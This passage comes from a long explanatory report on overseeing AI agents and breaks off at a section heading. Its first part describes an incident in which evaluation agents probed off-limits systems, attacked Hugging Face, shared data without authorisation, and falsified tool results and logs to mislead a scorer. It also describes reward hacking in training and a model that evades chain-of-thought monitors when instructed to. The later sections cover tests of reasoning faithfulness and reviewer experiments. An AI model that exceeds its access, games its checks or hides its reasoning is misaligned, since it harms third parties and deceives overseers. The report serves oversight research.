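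Ethical doubts occasionally changed what an agent did. One agent decided not to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset because it saw this as social engineering. But a search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none alerted one. One agent reasoned that it wasn't its task to report exposed login details.

### What old reasoning showed about training

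After the incident, OpenAI also reviewed past training and evaluation runs, including their chains of thought, and found that cheating had increased over the training runs that contributed to the research model. In one of these training runs, agents increasingly probed off-limits systems. Unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant overall, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

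Two training tasks suggest how this could happen. In one, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. In the other, an agent had to give a social media post a particular update time, but the page had no option to set one. The agent took control of the underlying system, changed the time there and also received a reward.

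This makes training a plausible cause of the agents' behaviour in July, but a rise during training doesn't show how much each reward contributed. The Decoder describes a stronger test suggested by METR, which is to remove parts of the training data and see whether the behaviour changes. Nobody outside OpenAI appears to have confirmed the rise, because the outside investigators' terms excluded the question of how the behaviour arose in training.

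The chains of thought existed before the attack, so reading them earlier might have prevented it. OpenAI had monitored research runs less closely than the coding agents its staff use. Metz and Stone reported in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that some people at OpenAI had seen parts of the problem. A team noticed agents reaching the internet in late May, more than six weeks before the break-in. OpenAI now accepts that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

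### Could the agents have falsified the record?

Because the agents expected a scorer to read their traces, they tried to change them. The two reports describe the results differently.

| | Wijk and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What the finding covers | About 1,300 transcripts that OpenAI supplied | The tampering attempts that OpenAI observed |
| Finding | At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contain falsified tool calls | None of the attempts affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see |
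| Apparent target | The automated scorer, with little sign of an attempt to deceive people | The automated graders, with little sign of an attempt to deceive people |
| Main uncertainty | Subtler falsification could have escaped notice | The claim doesn't cover attempts that OpenAI missed |

In the 96 transcripts, a tool call or its result differed from what had happened on the machine. All the cases the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot. In one, a command that should have returned "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST".

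The two findings can both be true if the graders and monitors use different logs from the transcripts that the investigators received. They can also both be true if OpenAI means only that its logs accurately stored every message to and from the agent, since an accurate log can still contain a false tool result. Neither report settles this. Wijk and colleagues hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publication, and their terms didn't cover checking its claims. Until OpenAI explains which logs it means, an investigator should check the agents' tool results against other systems.

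Agents had less success altering old entries. Some edited or deleted the log files they could reach, but this did not affect the transcripts, which a separate mechanism had produced. As far as anyone could tell, keeping the record out of agents' reach worked. The false tool results entered the transcripts because agents had tampered with the system that ran their commands.

The investigators found no sign that agents had manipulated their chains of thought to fool the scorer. One agent suggested that its thoughts might not be logged. This gives some reason to trust the motives described above, but agents that expect someone to read their reasoning might write differently.

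Simple gaps in the record also slow an investigation. The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated those from moments when an agent had learned the time. When they tested the method on about 139,000 known times, the median error was about 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours. OpenAI could have saved them this work by storing a time with every action.

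It was also sometimes unclear which agent had acted. The agents chose their own names on the message board, and one accidentally posted under another's name and triggered an unwanted response. Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically, but only 429 messages in the period carried a valid signature. The investigators tested whether they could trace messages to their authors by drawing 100 messages at random. They found the exact action behind 93 and the likely agent behind another six. They estimate that they had records of a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The rest was missing because some transcripts ended early or lost entries when a machine reset.

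### What limited the outside investigation

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits, though OpenAI had planned only one two-day visit. They began the first visit with about 80 selected transcripts. By the second they had about 285, which later proved to cover only around 30% of the relevant activity. They received a nearly complete set on the third visit, and only then discovered the falsified tool calls, one of their main findings.

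OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July and to seven questions. These limits excluded the message boards in May, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, and whether OpenAI's safeguards worked. METR had said investigators should be able to run the models involved and examine training data, according to The Decoder, and estimated that a full inquiry could take weeks or months. Wijk and colleagues could not run the research model that drove the attack.

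OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators write that they know of no important omissions beyond those they note. Wijk and colleagues explain in a footnote that OpenAI allowed them to publish only thirty passages of raw reasoning, while their private report had over a hundred. Readers therefore have to trust paraphrases for much of the evidence about motive. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

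Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes), so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, do most of the analysis. It made errors that they sometimes took a while to catch, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. Wijk called its analysis "very credulous" in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. The investigators noticed no case of the model lying to them, but doubted that they would have detected one.

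This weakness affects some findings more than others. A person can verify a spoofed command or a date by looking at the entry. To judge why 100 agents joined an attack, a reader has to interpret long passages of reasoning, and a credulous one might accept whatever motive an agent gave. The investigators warn that the model may have made the agents' reasoning look too innocent. A second analysis by an unrelated model, with people checking a random sample of both sets of labels, would show how much the conclusions depend on which model does the analysis.

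The investigators also say that people couldn't have done similar work in the time available. Without the model, they might have had to rely on a few dozen transcripts, with little idea of whether these were typical.

### Would OpenAI's safeguards have caught it?

OpenAI reports that its production safeguards would have flagged the incident as unsafe. Its three kinds of evidence all come from tests it ran itself after the incident.

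The first concerns classifiers that detect dangerous cyber activity. They would have flagged the agents' ExploitGym outputs, but the agents' assigned task was to exploit software. A classifier that flags all hacking would not distinguish an agent that stayed within its task from one that attacked Hugging Face.

Secondly, OpenAI repeated the evaluation with the software and instructions it uses in production, and the agents' tendency to compromise off-limits systems fell by a factor of more than 100. This is evidence of prevention rather than detection, and OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary. In the most relevant test, a model that reviews risky tool calls before they run would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. But OpenAI doesn't report how many runs it tested or how often the reviewer flagged harmless actions, which matters when an evaluation launches tens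 of thousands of agents.

OpenAI separately says that its current monitor, which reads agents' reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, because the agents were explicit about what they were doing. But OpenAI expanded its monitoring after the incident, when it already knew what such an attack looked like, and monitors generally do worse on violations nobody anticipated. A fairer test would run a monitor as it stood before July on all of that summer's evaluations and let outsiders count the misses and false alarms.

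These tests don't measure what people would have done with the warning. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders had an alert and knew that agents in an ExploitGym evaluation were using a message board, but the evaluation continued. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. That rule addresses the June failure more directly than a better monitor would.

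## Test whether the stated reasons can be trusted

OpenAI's claim that its current monitor would have caught the July attack assumes that agents write down what they intend. The agents in that attack did, but others may not. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) lists five conditions that must hold for chain-of-thought monitoring to work. Davies and Bearman want AI developers to publish a measurement for each one, but the retailer can also use the list to check its refund agent.

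| Condition | Check on the refund agent | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|
| The reasoning exists and the task requires it | Run known cases with the reasoning switched off | The agent can decide without writing anything down |
| People can read it | Rate a sample of the reasoning for clarity | Reviewers and monitors may misunderstand it |
| It is faithful | Plant cues, alter or remove the text, paraphrase it | The stated cause may not be the real one |
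| A monitor catches harm | Run the monitor on known violations | Violations get through even when the text reveals them |
| It adds to what the actions show | Run the monitor with and without the reasoning | Reading the reasoning isn't worth the cost |

The order of the checks matters, because a faithful chain of thought is no use if nobody can read it. When several checks fail, the earliest failure shows where monitoring first broke down. Every kind of failure that Davies and Bearman found in the research literature violates at least one of the five conditions, though they don't claim that the list is complete.

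### Whether the reasoning is needed and readable

The retailer should first find out what text it receives, because some providers supply a summary instead of the raw chain of thought. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when the UK government's AI Security Institute tested the model on long simulated cyber tasks, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing. A monitor that relies on such summaries may often have only the agent's actions to assess.

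*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why a model might need to write its reasoning down. Nearly all leading language models are Transformers, which pass information through a fixed number of layers each time they produce a piece of text. A long chain of dependent steps doesn't fit into one pass, so the model has to write down an intermediate result and read it back in to continue. On a hard enough task, some of the reasoning must therefore go through the text. On easier tasks, models often write out their reasoning anyway, but training or knowledge of a monitor could override this tendency.

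The refund decision is easy. A current model can probably work out, without writing anything, that two £120 lamps cost more than £200. The retailer can check by running the agent on 100 complaints with known answers, once with its reasoning on and once with it off. If the agent decides 94 correctly with reasoning and 93 without, it doesn't need the reasoning. In that case, a chain of thought with nothing suspicious in it is weak evidence that nothing improper influenced the decision.

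Customers can't always run this test. OpenAI has no current plans to let them switch off Astra's reasoning, so the retailer would have to rely on published results. AISI measured the length of the competition maths problems that models can solve with a 50% success rate without written reasoning. It was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI warns that Astra's figure may be too high if some of the problems were in its training data.

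Davies and Bearman propose scoring readability from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow), using a language model calibrated against human ratings. The score measures only clarity, so a clear but false explanation can still get a 4. AISI could generally understand Astra's reasoning, but found it more compressed than that of earlier models, with more unclear phrases. OpenAI's October 2026 report on misbehaving agents included plain-language interpretations alongside the original reasoning, presumably because readers would have struggled with the original. These interpretations also need to be checked.

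### Three kinds of unfaithful reasoning

Davies and Bearman distinguish three ways in which a readable chain of thought can fail to match the computation behind an answer.

The first problem is justification after the fact, where the model settles on an answer as soon as it has processed the prompt, then writes plausible reasons for it. A refund agent might decide to pay because the customer is angry, then write that each lamp is under the refund limit. To test for this, researchers add a cue to the prompt that changes the answer and check whether the cue appears in the stated reasoning.

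A model's written reasoning can help it compute without describing what it computes. Every extra word gives a Transformer another pass through its layers, so writing can help even when the words have little to do with the calculation. Researchers test for this by altering or removing the reasoning and checking whether the model's performance drops, as it should if the model relies on what the text says.

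The third is content hidden in the wording, also called steganography. The choice or order of words carries information that an ordinary reader doesn't notice. One can test for this by having another model paraphrase the reasoning and the original model continue from the paraphrase. If the original model does worse even though the apparent meaning is the same, it was relying partly on the exact wording.

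Suppose the retailer stops a copy of the refund run just before the payment, changes the line about the price per lamp to "the lamps total £240, which is over the limit", and lets the agent continue. If the agent still pays in nearly every rerun, that line probably didn't lead to the payment. If removing all the reasoning makes no difference either, the text may be a justification after the fact. If removing the reasoning makes the agent's decisions worse but changing what it says doesn't, the agent may be using the text as an aid to computation.

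These results can be misread. An agent might notice that an altered line contradicts the order data and correct it, which is good behaviour but would look like unfaithfulness. A paraphrase might leave out an order number, so someone should check that it preserves every fact before attributing a drop in performance to hidden content. Because each test targets a different failure, Davies and Bearman ask developers to report results from a set of tests instead of a single faithfulness score.

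### A planted-cue test with numbers

Suppose the retailer suspects that its agent favours long-standing customers, which the policy doesn't allow. To check, the retailer prepares 200 complaints in a test environment, each for more than £200 and with no approval on the ticket. It runs each complaint once unchanged and once with the line "Gold member since 2015" added to the customer's record. The numbers are invented.

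| | Without the line | With the line |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 200 | 200 |
| Paid without approval | 30 (15%) | 110 (55%) |
| Payments whose reasoning gives membership as a reason | 0 | 24 |

The line raised the share of payments by 40 percentage points, with a standard error of about 4, so the increase is very unlikely to be due to chance. By the same reasoning as the recall formula for monitors, the line caused at least about 80 of the 110 payments. Even if all 24 acknowledgements came from those 80, the agent acknowledged the line's influence in at most about 30% of the payments it caused.

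The other 86 payments are more useful to a reviewer because the agent didn't give membership as a reason in its reasoning, yet membership must account for at least 56 of them (65%). If a gold member gets an improper refund and the reasoning doesn't mention membership, the reviewer should still suspect that membership influenced the decision.

The count depends on what qualifies as an acknowledgement. It isn't enough for the agent to repeat the customer's record, or to write that membership makes no difference and then pay. Two people should label the runs separately and compare their labels.

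A single pair of runs proves little because a model's answers and explanations can vary from run to run. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on self-explanations, criticises existing faithfulness tests for overlooking the extent of this variation. It also cites evidence that asking a model to explain itself can make it worse at the task. When the retailer tests the agent, it should therefore ask for reasons exactly as it does in service.

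A good result for membership wouldn't show that the agent's explanations also mention a customer's anger when it affects a decision. If the line had raised the number of payments only from 30 to 33, the retailer would have had about three influenced runs to judge, too few to learn anything from.

### What researchers have found since 2023

Davies and Bearman trace the planted-cue test to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) by Turpin and colleagues, and the paraphrase test to *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) by Lanham and colleagues. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues examined whether models trained to reason at length acknowledge the cues they use. Korbak and colleagues cite Turpin's and Chen's papers as evidence that a chain of thought is an incomplete record of a model's reasoning.

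*Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) used self-consistency checks to test the explanations that models give for their answers. For example, a model can state what change to the input would reverse its answer, and researchers can then make that change and check whether the answer reverses. Faithfulness varied so much between models and datasets that the paper concluded such explanations cannot generally be trusted.

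Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) object in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that planted cues work only on models whose answers are swayed by them. As models improve, fewer are swayed, so the test becomes less informative even if the explanations are no more faithful. They ask instead whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. The retailer's test with three £90 lamps worked in much the same way.

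Mayne and colleagues gave 18 models descriptions of, for example, a patient or an employee, and asked for a yes-or-no judgement and an explanation. They then took a similar case from the same dataset, differing in at most two features, and had five other language models predict the first model's answer. Each predictor did this with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

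NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Normalised simulatability gain (NSG) is the improvement in predictors' accuracy from seeing an explanation, as a share of the largest improvement possible. If predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the score is 0.09/0.30, or 30%. Across 7,000 pairs of cases, the 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. Using the models' chains of thought instead of their explanations led to the same conclusion.

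So the explanations are informative, but most of the possible improvement was not achieved, partly because some models don't answer consistently. For Qwen3-32B, even a perfect predictor could have reached only 78%, compared with 36% using its explanations. Results also varied widely around the average, from 43% on diabetes cases to 6% on moral dilemmas.

Some explanations were misleading. In roughly 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. For example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between a car continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, whereas anyone relying on its stated principle would have predicted that it would continue.

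Mayne and colleagues also tested whether a model explains its own answers better than another model does. They replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. Self-explanations scored higher in all five model families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves, whereas *From Plausible to Actionable* calls genuine introspection unlikely. But the other models' explanations delivered about nine-tenths of the gain that self-explanations did, so most of the benefit may come from having any sensible account of the answer. A developer without access to an agent's own reasons could therefore get useful predictions from another model's account.

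The study covers yes-or-no judgements on short descriptions, where the models had no obvious reason to mislead anyone. Mayne and colleagues leave open whether the result holds for a model that is trying to hide something, and they warn that an average may not give enough assurance where safety is critical.

### What the dispute over explanation is about

In July 2025, Barez, Wu and colleagues argued in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that a chain of thought should not be taken as an explanation of a model's reasoning. In the same month, Korbak and colleagues argued that developers should monitor chains of thought and try to keep them monitorable. They also accept that a chain of thought leaves out some of the reasoning, but argue that it can still be a valuable extra layer of safety.

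The two papers set different standards. An explanation has to identify what produced the behaviour, while a monitor needs only text that looks suspicious more often when the agent breaks a rule than when it doesn't. Suppose the refund agent pays without approval because the customer is a gold member, but writes "I'll skip the approval to save time". A monitor would correctly flag the run even though the stated reason is false. But a developer who believed that reason would remove the instruction to settle complaints quickly, and the agent would keep favouring gold members.

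The two sides disagree about how much the examples of unfaithfulness prove. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Google DeepMind's safety team rejects the common inference from these examples that chains of thought are effectively useless. The team argues that unfaithfulness tends to occur on easy tasks, where the model doesn't need the text to find the answer. Korbak likewise says in the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* that researchers overstate the case by concentrating on such tasks. Davies and Bearman are stricter, and treat a readable chain of thought as useless unless it is faithful.

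The sceptical results matter most for the retailer, because refund decisions are as easy as many of the tasks tested. The argument from necessity applies better to an operation like the attack on Hugging Face, which probably took more planning than a model could do without writing. Even then, the argument implies only that some of the reasoning must appear in the text, and Korbak and colleagues concede that the incriminating part could be missing. The argument also covers fewer tasks as models learn to do more without writing, and AISI's result for Astra suggests this is happening quickly.

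### When sincere reasoning misleads the monitor

Reasoning can be faithful and still mislead a monitor. Suppose the refund agent mistakes the customer's remark about the shop for an approval and writes, "The shop has approved this refund, so I can pay." That is its real reason, so the text would pass every faithfulness test. A monitor that accepts the statement will not flag the payment, but it might have flagged it after seeing only a £240 refund and a ticket with no approval. Davies and Bearman count this as a failure of the fourth condition, because the monitor has the evidence but disregards it after reading the agent's reasoning.

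OpenAI notes that in earlier security incidents, other developers' models wrongly stated that parts of their environment were simulated and then acted outside their authorised scope. A monitor that shared this belief would have taken their actions for a harmless exercise. In one of OpenAI's own tests, Astra often described a workaround that broke the rules of a coding task as routine code cleanup, while GPT-5.6 Sol wrote more openly that it was bypassing a constraint. OpenAI considers this consistent with an increase in motivated reasoning, in which a model argues its way towards a convenient conclusion, but doesn't take it as proof of deliberate concealment.

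As with invented justifications, the monitor should check the agent's claims against records the agent can't alter, such as the approval on the ticket.

The fifth check can reveal whether a monitor is too easily misled by an agent's reasoning. Davies and Bearman recommend including a scenario with biased reasoning. Suppose that in 100 known violations, the monitor catches 70 from the actions alone and 88 when it can also read the reasoning. If 64 violations are caught both ways, the reasoning exposed 24 more but made the monitor miss 6 it had caught before, for a net gain of 18. Running both versions and reviewing every run that either one flags would catch 94, but would also produce more false alarms.

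### What training does to the reasoning

Penalising suspect reasoning during training can teach a model to hide that reasoning while continuing the behaviour. Developers should therefore use the reasoning to find and fix faults in the task, the rules or the scoring, without rewarding or penalising the reasoning itself. OpenAI's confessions method follows a similar principle by rewarding an honest report separately from the work.

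Korbak and colleagues warn that less direct pressure can also affect the reasoning. A penalty for length may lead a model to skip steps that a monitor needs. Training a model to give answers that people like may also change its reasoning, because the same weights produce both. Even the recommended practice of repairing loopholes that a monitor has found could, over many training runs, favour models with less revealing reasoning.

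However, they think supervising the reasoning could sometimes be justified. It might make some models safer, and a developer could reasonably accept a small loss of monitorability for a large improvement in behaviour. If monitorability falls during training, the developer can go back to an earlier saved version of the model.

A retailer that buys its model can do similar damage through its instructions. If it tells the agent to keep its reasoning brief and confident, the agent may leave out doubts that a reviewer would want to see. Models with more control over their reasoning are more likely to do this.

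### Monitorability in late 2026

OpenAI had described its models' reasoning as generally interpretable and easy to monitor. When it released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it reported that the model was substantially less monitorable than previous models. One of the largest changes is in controllability, which is how well a model follows instructions about its own reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. Low controllability is reassuring because a model that can't shape its reasoning on request probably can't disguise it either.

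| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning that followed such an instruction, in OpenAI's tests (750 to 1,250 tokens) | 60.9% | 16.1% |
| Reasoning that followed such an instruction, in AISI's tests | 93% | 48% |
| Deliberately wrong answers that a monitor caught from the reasoning, after OpenAI had told the model to avoid detection | Below 11% | Nearly 100% |

The two controllability rows come from different tests, so only the comparison within each row is meaningful. The last row shows what Astra can do on instruction, not how often it would try. But in one test, OpenAI found that just telling Astra about a monitor led it to write less, and that a monitor that read only the reasoning caught fewer violations.

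Monitorability also fell when nobody encouraged the model to hide anything. According to OpenAI, this is mostly because Astra writes shorter reasoning and sometimes almost none. When OpenAI compared reasoning of similar length, much of the gap closed for longer texts. The gap remained on two sets of tests, one on destructive actions and one on health questions that included a patient's opinion. In these, the opinion or other change shifted Astra's answers overall, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent argument, which is the pattern a planted-cue test exposes.

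Monitors that read only actions did better on Astra than on Sol, partly because Astra's final answers more often cited the information that had influenced them. Even so, monitors that read both actions and reasoning generally did worse on Astra than on Sol.

Full access to the run helped most when the harm was visible in the actions. In one test, OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy system, and a monitor that could see the whole run caught every successful attack. But when OpenAI told Astra and Sol to give wrong answers to multiple-choice questions on purpose, the first layer of its production monitoring caught almost none of either model's wrong answers. A deliberately wrong answer looks just like a mistake, so losing the reasoning does the most harm when a reviewer has to tell mistakes from deliberate violations.

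OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text, so the danger may be largely limited to misbehaviour that needs little reasoning, such as issuing an unapproved refund. OpenAI has not established why controllability rose. It is fairly confident that it did not directly grade the reasoning to any significant extent, so avoiding such grading may not be enough to keep a model monitorable.

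OpenAI justified the release mainly by Astra's better behaviour. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But a model that is harder to monitor would also get fewer flags.

According to Davies and Bearman's summary, the other two leading developers report smaller changes. Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models, and found slightly higher controllability in Claude Mythos 5.1 than in an earlier version. It still finds unfaithful reasoning in its audits, though less in more powerful models. Google DeepMind describes Gemini 4 Argon as "more challenging" to monitor than its earlier models, but finds the new model's reasoning legible and free of spontaneous obfuscation. For reasoning of the same length, Argon's controllability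 is no higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

Nobody can rank the three companies from these reports, because each defines and measures the properties differently and mostly tests its own models. Davies and Bearman judged that all three fully disclose how much the reasoning adds to monitoring, but only partly disclose the other four measurements. They want outside evaluators to repeat the audit with deeper access.

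TNW (2026) noted in its coverage of Astra that OpenAI researchers and critics of OpenAI had both signed the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues, who asked developers to publish monitorability results and weigh them when deciding whether to release a model. OpenAI published the results and released Astra anyway. It now says it will not accept further losses of monitorability beyond a limit, which it has not specified, unless it has new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations.

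## Measure whether explanations help people find faults sooner

A faithful explanation can still fail to save time. It may be too long to read, it may concern a step that nobody doubted, or checking it may take as long as finding the fault without it. To measure whether explanations help, a developer has to give people traces with known faults, show explanations to only some of those people, and compare how long the two groups take to find the faults.

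### Setting up a fair test

In an invented test, the retailer recruits 20 reviewers and gives each six traces from the refund agent, four with one known fault each and two with none. Ten reviewers, chosen at random, see the agent's reasoning, and the other ten get the same traces without it. Everyone has up to 30 minutes per trace. Each reviewer gets the traces in a different random order, so that practice and tiredness don't favour any one trace.

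Reviewers don't choose their own group, because the most experienced might all pick the same one, and the retailer would be measuring their experience. Clean traces are included because a reviewer who flags everything would otherwise get a perfect score. For each finding, the reviewer names the step and the cause, and the software records the time. "Something is wrong with this refund" doesn't count as a finding, because it's too vague for anyone to repair the fault.

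The planted faults should resemble real ones. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* describes many faults in an agent's reasoning, its use of tools, the software that coordinates its steps, and the environment it runs in. In a survey of practitioners, 83.8% of respondents said the paper covered the faults they had met. The retailer should plant faults from several of these areas, because the agent's reasoning might show a misread rule at once but give no sign of a broken payments tool.

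It's better to plant a fault by changing the agent's instructions or tools and running it again than by editing a finished trace, because an edited trace would contain reasons the agent gave in a different run. A fresh run also produces explanations that are wrong about as often as they would be in real use. An experimenter who writes correct explanations by hand measures only how much explanations help in the best case.

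Reviewers will also report problems that nobody planted, and some of these will be real. This happened to Ganesan, whose research agents reported that a checking program in the experimental setup crashed because it still contained placeholders, and that two benchmark files were identical. A judge who doesn't know which group each reviewer was in should therefore decide whether each unexpected finding is a real fault.

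The time measured should include how long a reviewer waits for explanations. In *Interactive Explanations*, Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2021) let 13 people without expertise in reinforcement learning question a bot that played a clone of Super Mario Bros. and correct its behaviour. The system took about 5 seconds to answer a "why didn't" question and about 15 to answer a "why did" question. Ten "why did" questions would therefore add about two and a half minutes of waiting.

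Twenty reviewers are fewer than the retailer probably needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 16(σ/d)²

people, where d is the difference in average time and σ is the standard deviation of the times within a group. If σ is 8 minutes and the retailer wants to detect a saving of 5, it needs about 41 people per group. With ten per group, it would reliably detect only a saving of about 10 minutes. The retailer can reduce the number by having each reviewer work on some traces with reasoning and on others without, with a random draw deciding which, because it can then compare people with themselves.

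### Counting faults that nobody finds

Some reviewers will reach the time limit without finding the fault, and leaving them out of the average can reverse the result. Suppose that without the agent's reasoning, four of ten reviewers find a fault, after 8, 10, 12 and 14 minutes. With the reasoning, nine of ten find it, at two-minute intervals from 6 to 22 minutes. The average time among those who found it is 11 minutes without the reasoning and 14 minutes with it, so the reasoning appears to slow reviewers down, even though from 6 minutes on, more reviewers had found the fault with it than without it.

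| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers who found the fault | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Average time among those who found it | 11 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Average time with each failure counted as 30 minutes | 22.4 minutes | 15.6 minutes |
| Time by which half the group had found it | More than 30 minutes | 14 minutes |

The first average makes the reasoning look harmful because it rewards a group for losing its slow searchers. With the reasoning, more of the slower people succeeded, and their times pulled the average up. The second average includes everyone:

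average = (min(T₁, L) + min(T₂, L) + … + min(Tₙ, L)) / n

Here Tᵢ is the time reviewer i needs, L is the limit, and n is the number of reviewers. The average still understates how long a search takes, because a reviewer who hadn't found the fault after 30 minutes would have needed longer, so the retailer should publish the average together with the share of reviewers who found the fault. The timer should keep running after a wrong finding, because otherwise a reviewer who blames the wrong step after five minutes would count as fast.

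### What the experiments found

Several research groups have run parts of such a test. In *Toward Debugging Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs with RLExplorer* (2024), Bouchoucha, Haj Yahmed and colleagues tested a tool that monitors a reinforcement-learning agent during training and warns the developer of likely faults. For instance, if the agent keeps repeating the same action, the tool reports the repetition and explains that the agent may be stuck on a mediocre strategy. The researchers planted five faults in a short program, including one that made the agent stop exploring too early.

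*ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) tested a tool that lets people search recordings of an agent by describing what they want to see, such as a car that starts in lane 1 and ends in lane 4. The comparison group watched clips that another program, HIGHLIGHTS, had picked as important. A car with a planted fault drove normally until it was in lane 2 with another car alongside, then tried to hit other cars. Participants had to name the trigger, and an exact answer scored 3 points.

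In *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026), the agent under review does scientific research. It stores each query, result and version of its code, and a language model called an audit agent answers questions about that record. Queen and colleagues generated a paper about one of the agent's runs, planted errors in it, and gave reviewers an hour to find them.

| Study | People | With the tool | Comparison | Time |
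|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchoucha and colleagues | 15 practitioners, who all worked by hand for 15 minutes and then with the tool for 10 | 3.13 of 5 faults | 0.87 of 5 faults | 216 against 427 seconds per diagnosis |
| Amitai and colleagues | 8 graduate students with ASQ-IT, 5 with HIGHLIGHTS | 1.88 of 3 points | 1.40 of 3 points | No comparison |
| Queen and colleagues | 4 reviewers with an audit agent, 4 without | 3.50 planted errors each | 0.25 planted errors each | One-hour limit, no times per finding |

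Only the RLExplorer study compared times, as the Whyline experiments had done for ordinary programs. In its published averages, people were twice as fast with the tool as by hand. But six of the 15 participants diagnosed nothing by hand, so they have no time per diagnosis, and Bouchoucha and colleagues don't explain how the average treats them. To include those six, we can divide the group's total time by the number of faults it found. By hand, the group found 13 faults in 225 minutes, or about 17 minutes per fault. With the tool, it found 47 in at most 150 minutes, or about 3 minutes per fault, which is more than five times as fast.

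The order of the phases makes both figures unreliable. Everyone worked by hand first and then continued on the same program with the tool, so the results with the tool include the benefit of anything people had learned in the first 15 minutes. Bouchoucha and colleagues tried to offset this by introducing the program beforehand and allowing less time with the tool, but neither step removes the advantage. People may also have found the easiest faults before they got the tool, which would make it look less useful. Using two programs of similar difficulty and a random order of phases would have dealt with both problems. The researchers also marked where the faults were, so the study measures how fast people diagnose a fault much more than how fast they locate one in a long trace.

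The largest gap is in the DiscoveryAgent study, where people with an audit agent found 14 times as many planted errors as people without one. Both groups had the paper and the code, but only the group with the audit agent had the stored record of the run. Some of the planted errors could misrepresent what was in the agent's logs, so the group without the record may have had no way to find them. A third group with the record but no audit agent would show how much each contributed.

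With four people per group, the result could also be due to chance, and Queen and colleagues call the study preliminary. Even if everyone in one group had beaten everyone in the other, dividing the eight people at random would produce that result one time in 35.

The audit agent didn't just encourage people to flag more things, because both groups submitted about the same number of findings that matched no planted error. The group with the agent submitted 33 findings, of which 14 matched and 19 didn't. The other group submitted 21, of which one matched and 20 didn't. Nobody can call the unmatched findings false alarms without checking them.

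The ASQ-IT result is the weakest of the three. The difference of 0.48 points has a standard error of about 0.6, so it could easily be due to chance. Amitai and colleagues put more weight on how people's answers changed. After seeing two clips of the faulty car, the ASQ-IT group averaged 1.0 point and the HIGHLIGHTS group 2.0. After using their tools to check their ideas, the ASQ-IT group rose to 1.88 and the HIGHLIGHTS group fell to 1.40.

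Part of that reversal comes from the scoring. At the first stage, people could list several triggers and get 2 points if the right one was among them. At the end, they had to choose one and could no longer score 2. Three of the five people in the HIGHLIGHTS group had scored 2, so their scores had to change. Two fell to 1 and one rose to 3.

### Giving reviewers a routine

People given the same explanations can use them very differently. Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021) warn in *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)* that without a rigorous process, assessments of the same agent may vary widely just because people go about them differently. They adapted the after-action review, which the US Army devised to learn from exercises. Reviewers establish what should have happened, what did happen and why, and then decide what to change.

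In two early studies by Dodge and colleagues, participants said the routine helped them organise their thoughts, and it led them to consider the agent from many angles. When the agent had a model of its world, participants could also use its explanations to show that its predictions were wrong. This is close to finding faults, because a developer can learn from a wrong prediction what the agent has misunderstood.

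In *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, Khanna, Dodge and colleagues then tested whether the routine helps people find an agent's faults. According to *How Far Are We?* (2023), people who used it found significantly more faults, and with greater precision. The precision matters because asking people for problems at every step could easily have produced more false alarms. However, people who find more faults don't necessarily find them sooner, and answering a fixed set of questions takes time.

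*How Far Are We?* adapted the routine for students assessing ChatGPT's faults in software engineering work. The researchers added a question about why each fault had occurred and looked at how this affected the students. A reviewer of the refund agent could similarly ask what the policy requires, what the agent did, what reason it gave, and whether the record supports that reason. These questions need no new software, so a retailer could test them before buying a tool.

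### Why satisfaction is a poor substitute

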